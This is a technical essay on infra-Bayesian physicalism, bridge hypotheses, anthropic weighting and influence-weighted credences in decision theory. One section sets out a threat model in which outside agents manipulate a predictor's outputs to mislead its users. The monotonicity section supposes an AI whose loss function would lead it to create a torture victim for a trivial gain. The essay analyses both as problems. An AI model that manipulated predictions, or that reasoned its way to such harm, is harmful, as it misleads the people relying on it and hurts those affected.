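Kosoy gave Filan an informal version, which compares how the physical universe would look if a program returned 0 with how it would look if the program returned 1. If the universe would look completely different, it runs the program, but if it would look the same, one can't be sure that it does.

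### One program and one bit

In a simple example, a program returns 0 or 1 and the physical universe is a single bit. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. There are two computational universes, so α is {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, and the program is running unless α is {0, 1}.

Suppose the bit always shows the program's output. If the program could return 0 and the bit show 0 without the program running, then α would be {0, 1}, and we could replace the output with 1 and leave the bit at 0. The hypothesis rules out that combination, so the program must be running. If instead the bit is stuck at 0 whatever the program returns, the hypothesis allows the combination, and the program need not be running.

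A noisy bit falls in between. Suppose it shows the correct output 90% of the time, as it would if it copied the program 80% of the time and otherwise showed a fair coin toss. The maximum probability that the program isn't running is then 20%. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, this maximum equals the overlap between the two distributions of physical outcomes.

| How the bit behaves | Highest probability that the program isn't running |
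|---|---|
| Always shows the output | 0 |
| Always shows the opposite of the output | 0 |
| Shows the output 90% of the time | 0.2 |
| Stuck at 0 | 1 |

The second row covers MacAskill's foreign calculator. An output with its sign reversed still depends on the sum, so the sum runs on both calculators, whatever the minus sign means. The test also excludes Putnam's wall, because the wall would look the same if *S* had returned something else.

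Kosoy and Appel also consider a case where the agent thinks the bit is equally likely to show the program's output or its opposite, and nothing physical records which. If the agent merges the two possibilities into one hypothesis, the bit has an even chance of being 0 whatever the program returns, so the program need not be running. If it treats them as separate hypotheses, the program runs under both. Their agent keeps its hypotheses separate when it applies the transform.

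The test works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. If the agent is certain that the program returns 0, replacing the output with 1 contradicts the hypothesis, so the program counts as running even if the physical bit is stuck. If the agent gives each output a probability of exactly one half, replacing every 0 with a 1 would make 1 certain, which also contradicts the hypothesis. No complete probability distribution can therefore imply that the program isn't running. Kosoy has remarked that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program is always running.

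This makes it doubtful that there is an objective fact about whether a program is running, because any mathematical fact that a hypothesis asserts automatically counts as physically settled. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge the problem and suggest a partial answer, which is that an agent that has learned the fact is part of the physical universe, so the fact has left a physical trace, and other agents who know this should agree. This answer works for facts that an agent has learned, but not for those that a hypothesis merely assumes.

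### Exact duplicates count once

The agent's loss, which it tries to minimise, depends only on *y* and α, that is, on the outputs of programs and on which outputs the physical world has settled. For each policy π, let *C*<sub>π</sub> be the set of pairs (*y*, α) in which the agent's program follows π. If hypothesis *i* has prior probability ζ<sub>i</sub>, the agent chooses

$$\arg\min_\pi\;\sum_i \zeta_i\;\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta[L(y,\alpha)]$$

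where θ ranges over the members of the transform of Θ<sub>i</sub> that are confined to *C*<sub>π</sub>.

This formula does not count copies. Kosoy told Filan that it makes no difference whether the universe runs one copy of you on a certain input or 80, and that the number isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of a program, but the number is less clear if the servers stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to catch errors. It is also unclear for a computer with thicker wires, since a thick wire could be regarded as several thin ones.

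Copies with different inputs still count separately. For example, if you are about to enter a room that is red or green, a universe may run one copy of you that sees red and another that sees green. Two identical copies may also matter indirectly if both take part in a larger computation that would be different with only one.

In the case of the coin and the 999 inert copies, the agent's program runs on its input whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the extra copies give the agent no reason to favour heads. In the choice between chocolate and exercise, any number of identical brief copies adds only one unit of pleasure. The theory also implies that copying a brain in severe pain adds no further pain, which was the main objection to counting identical experiences once. Kosoy's argument about wires shows that counting copies is difficult, but one could also respond by measuring the amount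 of computation instead of treating one copy and a million alike.

A hypothesis may also describe a universe that runs so many *different* versions of an agent that every possible history of the agent occurs somewhere. Much the same programs then run whatever the agent decides, so its loss under that hypothesis hardly depends on its policy. Kosoy and Appel observe that such hypotheses typically have little influence on the agent's choices, as do hypotheses in which the agent doesn't exist.

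### The five settings of the button example

According to Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), existence in this theory depends on whether a computation occurs anywhere in the universe, in any way. Kosoy and Appel provide the general test, which one can apply to *S* and its button.

The sealed simulation passes because the electrical states inside the casing would have been different if *S* had returned something else on *X*. Nobody needs to see those states, and wiping the memory afterwards doesn't matter, because a physical universe is a complete history. However, the hypothesis must describe the inside of the casing, since a description of only the outside would contain no trace of the simulation.

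The replay also passes, because a different answer from *S* would have produced a different recording and so a different playback. The test leaves out Chalmers's requirement that the playback be able to respond to another input. Even a slip of paper would pass if someone had copied the robot's answer onto it. By Ogren's account, arranging 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid is enough to run the calculation 7 × 9. The slip of paper settles only the final answer, whereas the playback also settles the intermediate steps, which one can treat as further programs.

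But in a world that contains the robot, the robot's own run already settles what *S* returns on *X*, so α is the same with or without the simulation and the replay. Whether a replay computes anything therefore makes no difference to the agent's loss. The predictor's model doesn't settle anything new about *S* on *X* either, but her payment depends on what *S* returns. The agent takes that dependence into account when it compares policies, as an FDT agent would.

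The simulation and the replay don't give the agent any more control over the owner's wealth. The simulation could still matter to the agent's decision if the sealed computer kept running and showed *S* a new image that depended on *S*'s answer. *S* would then run on a longer history that might occur nowhere else, and an agent that cared about its own experiences would have a reason to care which image came next.

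The theory also restricts the goals an agent can have. Its loss can refer directly only to computations, not to a physical bank account. Kosoy told Filan that a paperclip maximiser of this kind would want the universe to run a model of physics that contains many paperclips, and that it would value a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself. If *S* had to express its goal in this way, a sealed simulation that included an owner getting richer could satisfy it. The simulation would then no longer be inert, even though nothing outside the casing had changed. Avoiding bridge hypotheses in this way has a serious drawback, since most people who want a particular person to have money don't think a simulated payment would do.

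A Boltzmann brain settles what *S* returns if it holds together long enough to finish the computation, since its final state then depends on the answer, but not if it falls apart first. Kosoy has suggested, without giving a proof, that Boltzmann brains have no experiences under the quantum version of the theory.

### False memories

A Boltzmann brain's memories are false, and Kosoy and Appel treat false memories as a special case. An agent that took responsibility for every copy, even those that someone started with invented memories, could never trust what it remembered and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a policy determine the program's output on a history only if the universe has run the program at every earlier point in that history and the program chose the actions that the history records. They call this definition tentative.

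Kosoy explained to Filan that the required continuity is logical, not physical. An agent that sleeps and wakes with its memories intact has a continuous history. It also doesn't matter which process ran the earlier steps. If a Boltzmann brain's false memories exactly match the robot's real past, the brain's history counts as continuous because the robot already ran those steps, but it doesn't count if the brain remembers a life nobody has lived.

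The same rule gives different answers in Benja Fallenstein's two cases of a choice that nobody faces. In the original case, you hear that the coin landed heads, and on tails a predictor acts on what you would have chosen. Your life up to the announcement is the same on tails, so your policy also determines the choice you never face there. The agent chooses (B), as an updateless agent would. In the variant with Alpha Centauri, nobody on tails has ever lived with your memories of an ordinary star. Unless the predictor's own reasoning settles how you would have acted throughout that life, your policy doesn't affect what happens on tails, and the agent chooses (A). Kosoy and Appel's agent is therefore not fully updateless, although it chooses its whole policy in advance.

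Worst-case reasoning also weakens the argument that inert copies cancel out. Suppose there is no predictor, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether it is in the robot's world or in one where only a sealed simulation runs *S* and the owner loses $5,000 regardless. The worst outcome is a $5,000 loss whether *S* returns *press* or *leave*, so the agent is indifferent, even though pressing is better in the robot's world and no worse in the other. If the agent instead treats the two worlds as separate hypotheses and assigns each a probability, the constant loss cancels as before and the agent presses. Cancellation therefore depends on the agent having probabilities for the worlds that contain only disconnected copies.

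### An agent that can't want fewer programs to run

In its original form, the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. When the bit is stuck at 0, the program may or may not be running. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because a more detailed description of the universe can always reveal computations that a coarser one leaves out. For example, Kosoy told Filan that something smaller than quantum fields might encode a great many suffering people.

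An agent that plans for the worst case can't do anything about a program it dislikes, since in the worst case the program is already running. It therefore behaves as though its loss could never rise when more programs run. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. In a simple example, a selfish agent can have only two experiences, a red room and a green one. Its losses must satisfy

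$$L(\mathrm{neither})\ge L(\mathrm{red})\ge L(\mathrm{both}),\qquad L(\mathrm{neither})\ge L(\mathrm{green})\ge L(\mathrm{both})$$

so it can prefer red to green, but it can't prefer having no experience to being in a green room.

It follows that death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and that the destruction of everything that matters is the worst for an unselfish one. Adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. In Kosoy and Appel's loss function for selfish agents, only the best-off copy counts.

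Most people do not have preferences like this. Suppose an agent can create someone who will be tortured for a century, and that a child will get an ice cream if it does. The agent assumes that the same torture is already happening somewhere, and since duplicates count once, another instance makes things no worse. It doesn't assume that the child's pleasure is already happening, because that would be good news, so it counts the pleasure as a gain and creates the victim.

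Kosoy and Appel considered several responses: humans may not be the kind of agent the theory describes, a person who prefers death to great suffering may give some probability to an afterlife, perhaps we should accept the strange preferences, or the formalism may be wrong. They also argued that an AI with such a loss function might do little harm in practice, because it would choose badly mainly when the alternative was the destruction of everything, or when it could create several disconnected worlds. The second case is serious for an agent deciding whether to run copies in sealed boxes.

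Kosoy replied to the torture example that the principle depends on both worst-case reasoning and the assumption that anything might be running somewhere. Kosoy and Appel adopted that assumption because it made the mathematics behave well when a description becomes more detailed, but they don't know whether the theory needs it.

### Ogren's revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* drops the assumption, following a proposal by Kosoy. Ogren defines a *conservative* bridge transform, which keeps only the distributions from the original transform in which the physical world determines as little as possible. It then restores the possible replacements of outputs and the mixtures that the theory requires. Under the new transform, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

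When the bit is stuck at 0 and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, the program now definitely isn't running. An agent can therefore prefer that a painful computation not run, and act on that preference. A selfish agent with several different copies no longer has to care only about the luckiest one. Exact duplicates still count once, because the loss depends only on *y* and α.

The revision also fits the sealed casing better. If a hypothesis fully describes the casing and there is no computer inside, the agent can conclude that nothing there runs *S*, which it could never be sure of under the original transform.

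The drawback is that learning a mathematical fact can make a program start to count as running. Ogren gives an example with two computational universes and only one possible physical state. If the agent has no idea which computational universe is correct, the conservative transform implies with certainty that physics does not determine the answer. If the agent then becomes certain that the first is correct, the transform implies that physics determines that it is, although the physical state is the same. Under the original transform, a more informative hypothesis could only narrow the possibilities, but here it introduces one that the agent had excluded.

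This is harder to accept than Ogren's brief treatment suggests, because an agent that wants a computation not to run may now have a reason not to learn its result. Ogren presents something close to this as an advantage, since an agent can estimate how a person would react to pain without settling every detail, and so without running the person. This caution makes sense when learning the result requires a detailed simulation, but less so when the result is simply part of a hypothesis and no physical process has computed it.

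Kosoy also thinks that part of the monotonicity principle still holds as a limit on what an agent can learn. An agent can learn that a program is running, but evidence can't make the agent confident that a program is *not* running.

### Quantum mechanics and other tests of the theory

Kosoy hoped the theory would explain quantum mechanics without many worlds, and told Filan that there would be only one copy of each observer, except when observers perform strange experiments on themselves. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* tests the idea on a model agent that records its observations on a memory tape. The hypothesis gives every possible measurement the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts, but places no constraint on the correlations between measurements.

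The claim about a single copy is false in general. A counterexample shows that the universe can run the agent on two incompatible histories, so the theory becomes a form of the many-worlds interpretation. The exact probabilities don't always match the standard ones either, but a weaker result holds. If, according to quantum mechanics, the agent is very unlikely to observe something, the highest probability that no copy observes it is close to one, and if the observation is very likely, that probability is close to zero. The analysis uses the original transform, and Ogren notes that several of the proofs depend on monotonicity.

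*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also says that the definition of the transform doesn't yet "feel fully principled". The definition tests every replacement rule *s*, including rules that scramble the outputs of unrelated programs together. With one program and one bit, a rule can only change the output by fixing or reversing it, so this problem doesn't appear. The results about quantum mechanics rely mainly on the fact that, for any two computational universes, some rule turns the first into the second, so they might still hold in some form under a better definition.

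A more philosophical objection is that the theory assumes what it ought to explain. It begins with a universe that has both a physical state and an assignment of outputs to programs, but someone who is unsure when a brain or computer is running an algorithm may see no reason to believe in that assignment. Kosoy replies that a philosophical claim earns support if it leads to an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. By that standard the theory has made progress, but the loss of the single-copy result and the side effects of both transforms show that the requirements are in tension. Kosoy now calls the theory *formal computational realism*, a name closer to the terminology of academic philosophy, and adds that it can even be seen as a rejection of physicalism, since on this view a physical theory has no meaning until it is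 combined with beliefs about computation.

Kosoy and Appel didn't prove that their agents learn well, and in 2025 Ogren still considered the missing connection to learning theory the theory's biggest gap. In notes on how to fill this gap, Kosoy divides an agent into a simulator that runs computational experiments, a learner that studies the results, and a controller that acts in the world. The policy then applies only to copies of the learner that have a working connection to the simulator and the controller, because the learner's experiments must be reliable and its outputs must mean something outside it. A computation can still matter to such an agent wherever it runs, but the agent takes responsibility only for copies of the learner with these connections.

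## Coupling to actions as the test in a bridge hypothesis

Kosoy's restriction on learners resembles a general rule that could apply to bridge hypotheses, under which an agent may take itself to be a given process only if that process's output has some effect. Most bridge hypotheses deal only with percepts, which can't distinguish the robot from the sealed simulation. Even the internal readings that *Building Phenomenological Bridges* counts as data, such as how much memory the agent's program is using, can't distinguish them. A high reading shows that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory, but the sealed machine may have as much memory as the robot.

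A bridge hypothesis with two ends has three parts:

- a physical model of the world
- a *percept end*, which is the place in the model where *X* enters the instance, with a rule for reading *X* off the physical state there
- an *output end*, which is the place where the answer leaves, with a rule for which physical event is *press* and which is *leave*

The robot's input end is its camera, and its output end is the line to the arm's motor. Even the sealed simulation has a memory cell that could be named as its output end, since the cell holds the answer until the machine wipes it. The coupling rule therefore also requires the earlier overwriting test, in which changing the answer at the output end alone must change something else in the model.

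The rule includes the predictor's model only if "something" covers anything the agent values, not just the arm. The rule can then be a strict *filter*, which counts an instance fully if overwriting its output can change what the agent values and ignores it otherwise. It can also be *influence weighting*, which counts an instance in proportion to the size of that change, called the instance's importance weight.

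### Equal counting, description length and influence

The main alternative is to count all instances equally, as SIA does. *CDT EDT UDT* summarises Jessica Taylor's result that a causal agent using SIA can behave like an updateless one. Such an agent discards inert copies only when it evaluates its options, whereas the coupling filter removes them from its credences.

Counting only the copies that can affect the agent's actions makes the agent's other assumptions matter less. In the case of the coin and the 999 inert copies, this filter leaves one copy whether the coin lands heads or tails. SIA and SSA then both give heads a probability of one half, and it makes no difference whether the agent links its copies' choices or evaluates causally. Under every combination of these assumptions, the agent values both bets as the updateless agent does.

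But the filter is all-or-nothing. Suppose each of the 999 copies also earns the owner a thousandth of a cent by accepting Bet 1. All of them now pass the filter, so an agent with SIA and linked choices is again almost certain of heads and accepts the bet, which still loses about 50 cents on average. Influence weighting has no such jump, because the 999 tiny effects add up to about one cent.

A third approach weights each instance by how easy it is to describe. To compare the methods, suppose a world contains the robot, the predictor's model and 98 sealed simulations. Pressing still earns $1,000, but the predictor now pays only $2,000 for *leave*. Suppose it takes 20 bits to pick out the robot, 22 to pick out the model and 30 to pick out any one simulation, and that each extra bit halves the weight. The last column shows how much better leaving the button looks to an agent that evaluates causally.

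| Weighting | Robot | Predictor's model | All 98 simulations | Advantage of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal count | 1% | 1% | 98% | +$10 |
| Filter | 50% | 50% | 0 | +$500 |
| Description length | 74.3% | 18.6% | 7.1% | −$372 |
| Influence | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0 | +$1,000 |

Leaving the button is better for the owner by $1,000. Weighting by description length leads to the wrong choice because it gives the robot four times the model's weight, although a dollar from the predictor is worth as much as a dollar from the button. An agent that links its copies' choices would avoid this mistake because it would compare the owner's total under each answer and ignore the weights within the world. Influence weighting also gives the right amount here, but only by a coincidence of the numbers.

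### UDASSA

Weighting by description length comes from *UDASSA* ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), which Wei Dai proposed on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected. It builds on *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction based on every program that could have produced the data so far, with a program's prior weight halved for each extra bit of length. UDASSA extends this weighting to descriptions of which observer you are.

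*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025) lists three parts that such a description would need: a complete model of physics, a bridge that maps any region of space and time to the experiences there, if any, and a pointer to the region that is you. Each part adds bits to the description, and only the pointers differ in the table.

This approach can handle cases with too many copies for SIA. Suppose a universe has 2<sup>300</sup> places where a brain could form, and a Boltzmann brain with your present experiences forms in one out of every 2<sup>100</sup>. There are then 2<sup>200</sup> such brains. Picking one out by its coordinates takes 300 bits, so each has a weight of 2<sup>−300</sup>, and together they have a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>. If a description by landmarks can pick you out in 60 bits, you outweigh all of them together by a factor of 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion. But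 if you too can be picked out only by coordinates, you have the same weight as any one of the 2<sup>200</sup> brains.

UDASSA also has an answer to the problem of thick wires. Christiano has argued that a computer two atoms thick gets twice the weight of a computer one atom thick, because there are two equally short ways to point at the computation. Splitting it into two thin computers then leaves the total weight unchanged. A drawback is that a simulated person would have reason to want thicker wires, even though they wouldn't feel the change.

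The main difficulty is that nobody knows which pointers are shortest, and the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. If the shortest description of a person used their room number, the person in room 1 would need one binary digit and the person in room 1,000,000 would need twenty. The first would get over 500,000 times the weight of the second, for no reason either of them could recognise. Ease of description also has little to do with influence. A technician could make a sealed simulation easier to point at by painting an enormous number on the casing, but its output still wouldn't affect anything outside.

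*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* is mainly about consciousness, but its argument, which comes from a writer called cube_flipper, matters for any bridge that looks for computations. A bridge from a simple physical quantity to experience, such as the state of the electromagnetic field, only has to find that quantity in the physical model. A bridge from computations to experience also has to interpret what it finds. Programs run on machine code, machine code runs on logic gates, and gates consist of electrical components, so the description gets longer with each layer. Solomonoff induction favors shorter descriptions, so by this standard we should prefer the physical bridge.

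The post's author doubts the conclusion and suspects there is a short general account of what it takes to implement a computation, in which case the extra layers would add little complexity. But nobody has produced such an account, and the author concedes that a correct one might not be computable. A reader adds that the physical bridge might also become more complex if a mind kept moving to new kinds of hardware and reported no change. cube_flipper expects the experience really would change.

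Naming an arm and a camera avoids some of this complexity, because both can be identified without interpreting what happens between them. This is enough for an agent that only wants to know which body is its own, but an agent that wants to find the predictor's model of it still has to recognise its own program on another machine. Solomonoff induction rewards only the prediction of observations, so specifying an output end adds bits to a hypothesis without improving its predictions, unless the agent's actions help to predict what it sees. The reason for requiring an output end therefore has to come from decision-making.

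### Aliens with zoos

Influence weighting has also come up as a way to protect predictors from manipulation. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which MIRI (2017) listed as new in its March newsletter, considers an *inductor*, a program that predicts how a sequence of bits will continue. In its example, a person will spend a year thinking in a sealed room and then write down some conclusions. The inductor's users don't want to wait, so they give it data from a sensor and ask it to predict what the person will write.

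Christiano had already described how such a forecast could go wrong if the inductor uses Solomonoff's method. Some of the programs it considers describe whole universes in which intelligent beings may evolve. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes the strategy he imagined for these beings. They look for places where someone uses this kind of prediction to make important decisions, and weight each place by something like its importance to them. They then try to control their own universe's output so that it matches the sensor's data until a false prediction would be useful to them.

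Their advantage is that they can reason about who would be feeding this particular string to this kind of inductor, which Solomonoff induction can't do. One might therefore build a *naturalized* inductor, which considers all the inductors in the physical universe that receive the same string and predicts what they will receive next. But this inductor is vulnerable to a different attack. Alien civilisations could guess the string, build many inductors of their own, and feed each of them the string followed by a message designed to manipulate whoever reads it. If there are 999 alien inductors for each human one, a naturalized inductor that counts them equally predicts the aliens' message with 99.9% probability.

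Even if the inductor could learn to recognise simulations and leave them out, the aliens could use real planets instead. Some of the many galaxies could hold "zoos", planets much like those where life evolves naturally, each with an inductor and a person in a sealed room. Nanobots on each planet would influence what the person wrote. These people would not be simulated, so a rule against simulations would not exclude them.

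The inhabitants of a natural Earth are likely to have more influence over the rest of the universe than those of a zoo Earth. This suggests giving more weight to inductors whose predictions guide important decisions. If the natural Earth will affect a million planets and each of the 999 zoo Earths will affect only itself, the natural Earth gets 1,000,000/1,000,999 of the weight, or 99.9%.

The remedy needs a measure of importance, and the aliens can exploit any mistakes in it. Suppose the measure counts the volume of space that a planet's inhabitants can reach, including useless regions. The aliens can give every zoo Earth access to a useless region as large as the natural Earth's whole future. The weights are then equal again, and the aliens have given up nothing they want. The post compares this to acausal trade, in which distant parties bargain by predicting each other without communicating,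 and which can go badly for anyone who doesn't know in advance which resources they value. The author thought that getting the measure right before doing any induction was "a pretty hard problem" and was pessimistic about it, as was Christiano when the two discussed it.

We should be able to predict a person in a room without thinking about aliens at all. A *speed prior* penalises programs that need a lot of computation, so it might ensure this by penalising the large universe around a zoo. The author doubts that this would work with Solomonoff induction, because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about the chance of being in a zoo without simulating one. It seems fair to ask, as a commenter does, how such a program could predict what the aliens would write without simulating them.

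### A utility function in place of a weight

Another commenter argues that the agent doesn't need a separate measure of importance. If you think it likely that aliens have made copies of you that are about to see something strange, it is rational to take seriously the possibility that you are one of them. But if the copy on Earth can have a much larger effect than the others, you should still act as if you were on Earth. A *consequentialist* agent, which chooses by the value of the outcomes, will do this without any special weighting if it has the correct utility function.

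For example, suppose there is one natural Earth and 999 zoos, and a plan would gain 1,000,000 units of value on the natural Earth and lose 10 in each zoo. The agent is 99.9% sure that it is in a zoo, but it adopts the plan because the net gain is 1,000,000 − 9,990 = 990,010.

The commenter doubts that this solves the problem, since someone has to give the agent its utility function. One method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system infers a teacher's goals from the teacher's behaviour. If aliens can corrupt the agent's predictions about the teacher, they can corrupt the goals the agent infers. The post's author agrees that the method only moves the problem to another level.

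The commenter also suggests a repair in two parts. The first is to let hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code with little added complexity. If that code is ten million bits long, a hypothesis of the form "find the place where this code runs" would normally need all ten million bits to specify the code, but with this change it needs almost none. This should bring the correct hypothesis to roughly the same probability as the malicious ones. However, it also provides a simple bridge to every copy of the code, including the sealed ones.

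The second part deals with the malicious hypotheses that remain. These have to agree with the correct hypothesis most of the time, because they lose probability whenever the agent observes that they predicted the teacher wrongly. The agent could therefore learn only what the teacher is trying to achieve in the period when the hypotheses agree, and heavily discount later times. The author thought this was a decent approach for anyone content with an agent that learns *instrumental* goals, which are useful as steps towards other goals.

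### Counting the stakes twice

An agent that uses both a good utility function and influence weights makes a mistake. Suppose four copies of an agent must all choose the same act. Act *X* gives 1 unit each to only three of them, and act *Y* gives 2 units to only the fourth. The total is 3 for *X* and 2 for *Y*, so an agent that cares about all four should choose *X*.

With equal weights, the agent has a credence of 1/4 in being each copy. It values *X* at 3/4 and *Y* at 2/4, which gives the right answer. With influence weights, the fourth copy counts twice as much as each of the others, so the credences are 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The agent then multiplies by the gains:

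$$X:\;\tfrac15+\tfrac15+\tfrac15=\tfrac35\qquad\qquad Y:\;\tfrac25\times 2=\tfrac45$$

It chooses *Y*, by 4 to 3. The calculation counts the fourth copy's larger gain twice, once as a reason to think that the agent is that copy and once as the amount that the copy would gain.

Suppose *n* copies each gain *s* from one act and a single copy gains *S* from the other. The first act is better if *ns* is greater than *S*, but an agent that counts the stakes twice takes it only if *ns*² is greater than *S*². The two conditions agree when each act benefits only one copy, which is why influence weighting gave the right choice in the table. They also agree when all the copies have the same stakes. The filter never causes this error within a single world, because the copies it removes would have added nothing to either total.

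Critics see double counting in SIA with linked choices, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* tries to excuse it. That double counting differs slightly from the kind here, because the agent counts the number of copies twice rather than what each copy can change.

Influence weights are safe if they *replace* the stakes. Suppose each of the four copies votes for the act that is better where it is, and its vote is weighted by its influence. *X* gets three votes of weight 1, *Y* gets one vote of weight 2, and *X* wins by 3 to 2. The proposal for inductors is similar. Its users ask what the person in the room will write and then act on the forecast as though they were on the natural Earth. They never consider what would be at stake for them in a zoo, so the stakes enter only through the inductor's weights. An agent that used the same forecast but also allowed for the stakes in each zoo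 would count them twice.

### Paralysis, forecasts and a loose cable

Suppose a drug paralyses a patient for a day. She can see the ceiling and hear the nurses, but her decisions can't move her muscles. If an instance needs a working actuator at the moment it decides, she isn't an instance that day. Every hypothesis about where she is then has zero weight, so she has no credences, unless another copy of her sees the same ceiling and can move.

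The natural reply is that the patient's decisions have delayed effects. If a nurse reads out a code that will be worth $1,000 tomorrow, the patient can memorise it or let her mind wander. Overwriting that choice would change what she can do tomorrow, so the choice has an importance weight of $1,000 even though it causes no movement today. A bridge hypothesis therefore has to count what the agent stores for later use as part of its output.

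Permanent paralysis is a harder case. In the discussion of *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger says that a complete bridge hypothesis for an agent that can die should state which physical conditions correspond to having no data at all. The agent has to form this belief before it dies, since it can't update afterwards. If an instance must affect the outside world to count, permanent paralysis becomes one of these conditions, even though the patient still sees the ceiling. If she cares how she feels, she can still choose to think about something pleasant, so she passes the broader test of affecting something she values. She then has a reason to pay for a room with a view before the paralysis begins. *S* cares only about its owner's wealth, so it would fail the broader test in her position.

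A program whose only output is a forecast gives a different result. Suppose its only input is a pressure reading that is the same every day, so it always displays the same probability of rain. A farmer looks at the screen only on cloudy days, which are one day in ten. It rains on 60% of the cloudy days and 10% of the others. The program should display 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15% if every run counts equally, but 60% if only the runs that someone reads count.

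The second number, 60%, is right whenever the farmer sees it. But if he takes it for an average over all days and adjusts it for the clouds, he ends up at 93%, because both he and the program have allowed for the clouds. An inspector who checked a log of the whole year would find that the program had displayed 60% every day and that it had rained on only 15% of them. The inspection would also mean that someone had read the output of every run. Which forecast counts as accurate therefore depends on who will use it. The program has no goals from which to calculate importance weights, so someone else has to supply them, which was the difficulty with the zoos.

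In the last test, *S* can't tell whether the cable to the robot's arm is attached, and there is an even chance that it has come loose. If the arm is its only output, *S* should choose as if the cable were attached, because its choice has no effect otherwise. Now suppose *S* also has a loudspeaker and can use it to call a technician, who charges $100 and will reconnect the arm if necessary. Calling the technician and then pressing the button earns $900 in either case. Pressing without calling earns $1,000 or nothing, an average of $500. Under a rule that counted only instances with a working arm, *S* would be certain that the cable was attached, so it would never call and would earn $400 less on average. The broader rule counts *S* in both cases because the call has an effect in both, so *S* keeps its credence of one half.

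The rule can also do harm when an agent applies it to its own future. Suppose the cable is attached tonight but has a 10% chance of coming loose by morning, when the button will be worth $1,000. Tightening the cable costs $5 and has an expected benefit of $100. If *S* assumes that any future instance of itself will be coupled, it will see no reason to spend the $5. Similarly, an agent that couldn't represent its own destruction might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happened. Bensinger argues against fixed bridges, and thinks his case is strongest where the hardware is likely to change. His argument also applies here, so an agent should be able to learn whether it is coupled.

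### Whether influence can come before a world model

The rule can look circular. An agent needs a model of the world to judge which instances have influence, but it needs to know where its percepts arise in that model to learn about the world from them.

The test isn't circular if the agent applies it inside each hypothesis. Every complete hypothesis contains a physical model, so the agent can ask what would change in *that* model if it overwrote the answer at the output end. The agent doesn't need to know beforehand which model is true, but its goals must apply to every model it considers, which was Slepnev's point about paperclips.

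This reply works well for the filter but less well for influence weights, which compare hypotheses with one another. Suppose one hypothesis adds a contrived law to ordinary physics, under which a distant star explodes and destroys 10<sup>20</sup> lives whenever *S* returns *press*. If the law takes 100 bits to state, the hypothesis has a prior of about 10<sup>−30</sup>. Let the ordinary stakes be equivalent to one life. The expected loss from the contrived law is 10<sup>−30</sup> × 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>−10</sup> lives, which *S* can ignore. If *S* first multiplies the weight of the hypothesis by what is at stake, the figure becomes 10<sup>−30</sup> × 10<sup>40</sup>, or ten billion, and *S* never returns *press*. An ordinary expected-value calculation also has trouble with hypotheses like this if the stakes are large enough, but influence weighting runs into it at much smaller stakes,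 and a malicious hypothesis can gain weight just by involving large stakes.

### Beliefs that depend on goals

Influence weights also produce something close to wishful thinking. Suppose someone has already drawn a lottery and offers an agent a sealed ticket for $10. The ticket has a 1% chance of being worth $500. Buying it gains $490 if it is the winner and loses $10 if it isn't, for an average loss of $5.

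The agent's decision matters 49 times as much if the ticket is the winner. With influence weights, its credence that the ticket will win is therefore

$$\frac{0.01\times 490}{0.01\times 490+0.99\times 10}\approx 0.33$$

and buying the ticket seems to gain about $156 on average. A second agent would lose the same $10 but has no use for the prize. It has the same amount at stake in both cases, so its credence stays at 1%. The two agents are looking at the same ticket and neither has any evidence that the other lacks, yet they disagree by a factor of 33. If they tried to pool what they knew, they would have nothing to exchange.

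The best defence of influence weights is to treat them as measures of how much each possibility matters, rather than as beliefs. This works if Demski is right that a robot's code need not distinguish probability from care. It removes the paradox about the ticket, since two agents with different goals naturally care about different possibilities. But the agent has then already accounted for the $490 and mustn't multiply by it again, and it still needs an ordinary probability of 1% to calculate the weight.

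The filter depends less on the agent's goals, because both agents have something at stake whether or not the ticket wins. It still depends on them in borderline cases, where an instance may affect something that one agent values and another doesn't. A filter that required only that something outside the instance respond to its output would avoid this, but it would admit the technician's replay and every machine whose output slightly warms the room.

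### Percepts that the rule predicts badly

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of an agent, and 999 of them are in sealed machines that are about to show them a blank white screen. The remaining copy is in the robot and will keep seeing the button. Under either version of the coupling rule, every copy is certain it will see the button, and 999 of them are wrong.

One defence of the rule is that these mistakes do no harm. If the agent bets on what it will see next, only the robot's bet moves any money, and the robot wins. Now suppose that the white screen is painful, that the agent cares about this, and that bracing for it reduces comfort by 1 unit but prevents a loss of 5. Each sealed copy can then gain 4 units by bracing, so it is no longer inert. The filter now includes all 999 copies, and the agent expects the white screen. The filter leads to confident mistakes about percepts only where the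 agent's present answer can't affect anything it values.

Influence weights do worse, because they distort the odds even among copies that count. If half of the agent's copies will see red and half will see green, and those about to see red have nine times as much at stake, every copy assigns a 90% probability to seeing red. An agent that uses this probability to test its physical theories will reject true theories whenever the copies with less at stake see what those theories predict.

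Even the filter can interfere with learning if a copy's situation is going to change. Suppose someone will open one of the sealed machines tomorrow and connect it to a new arm. If the copy inside applies the filter only to its present outputs, it is sure today that it already controls an arm. When its commands do nothing, it will conclude that the arm is broken or that it has misunderstood how arms work, and it will still hold that false belief when the new arm arrives. If the test includes delayed effects, this copy can count as a program that has no arm today but will have one tomorrow.

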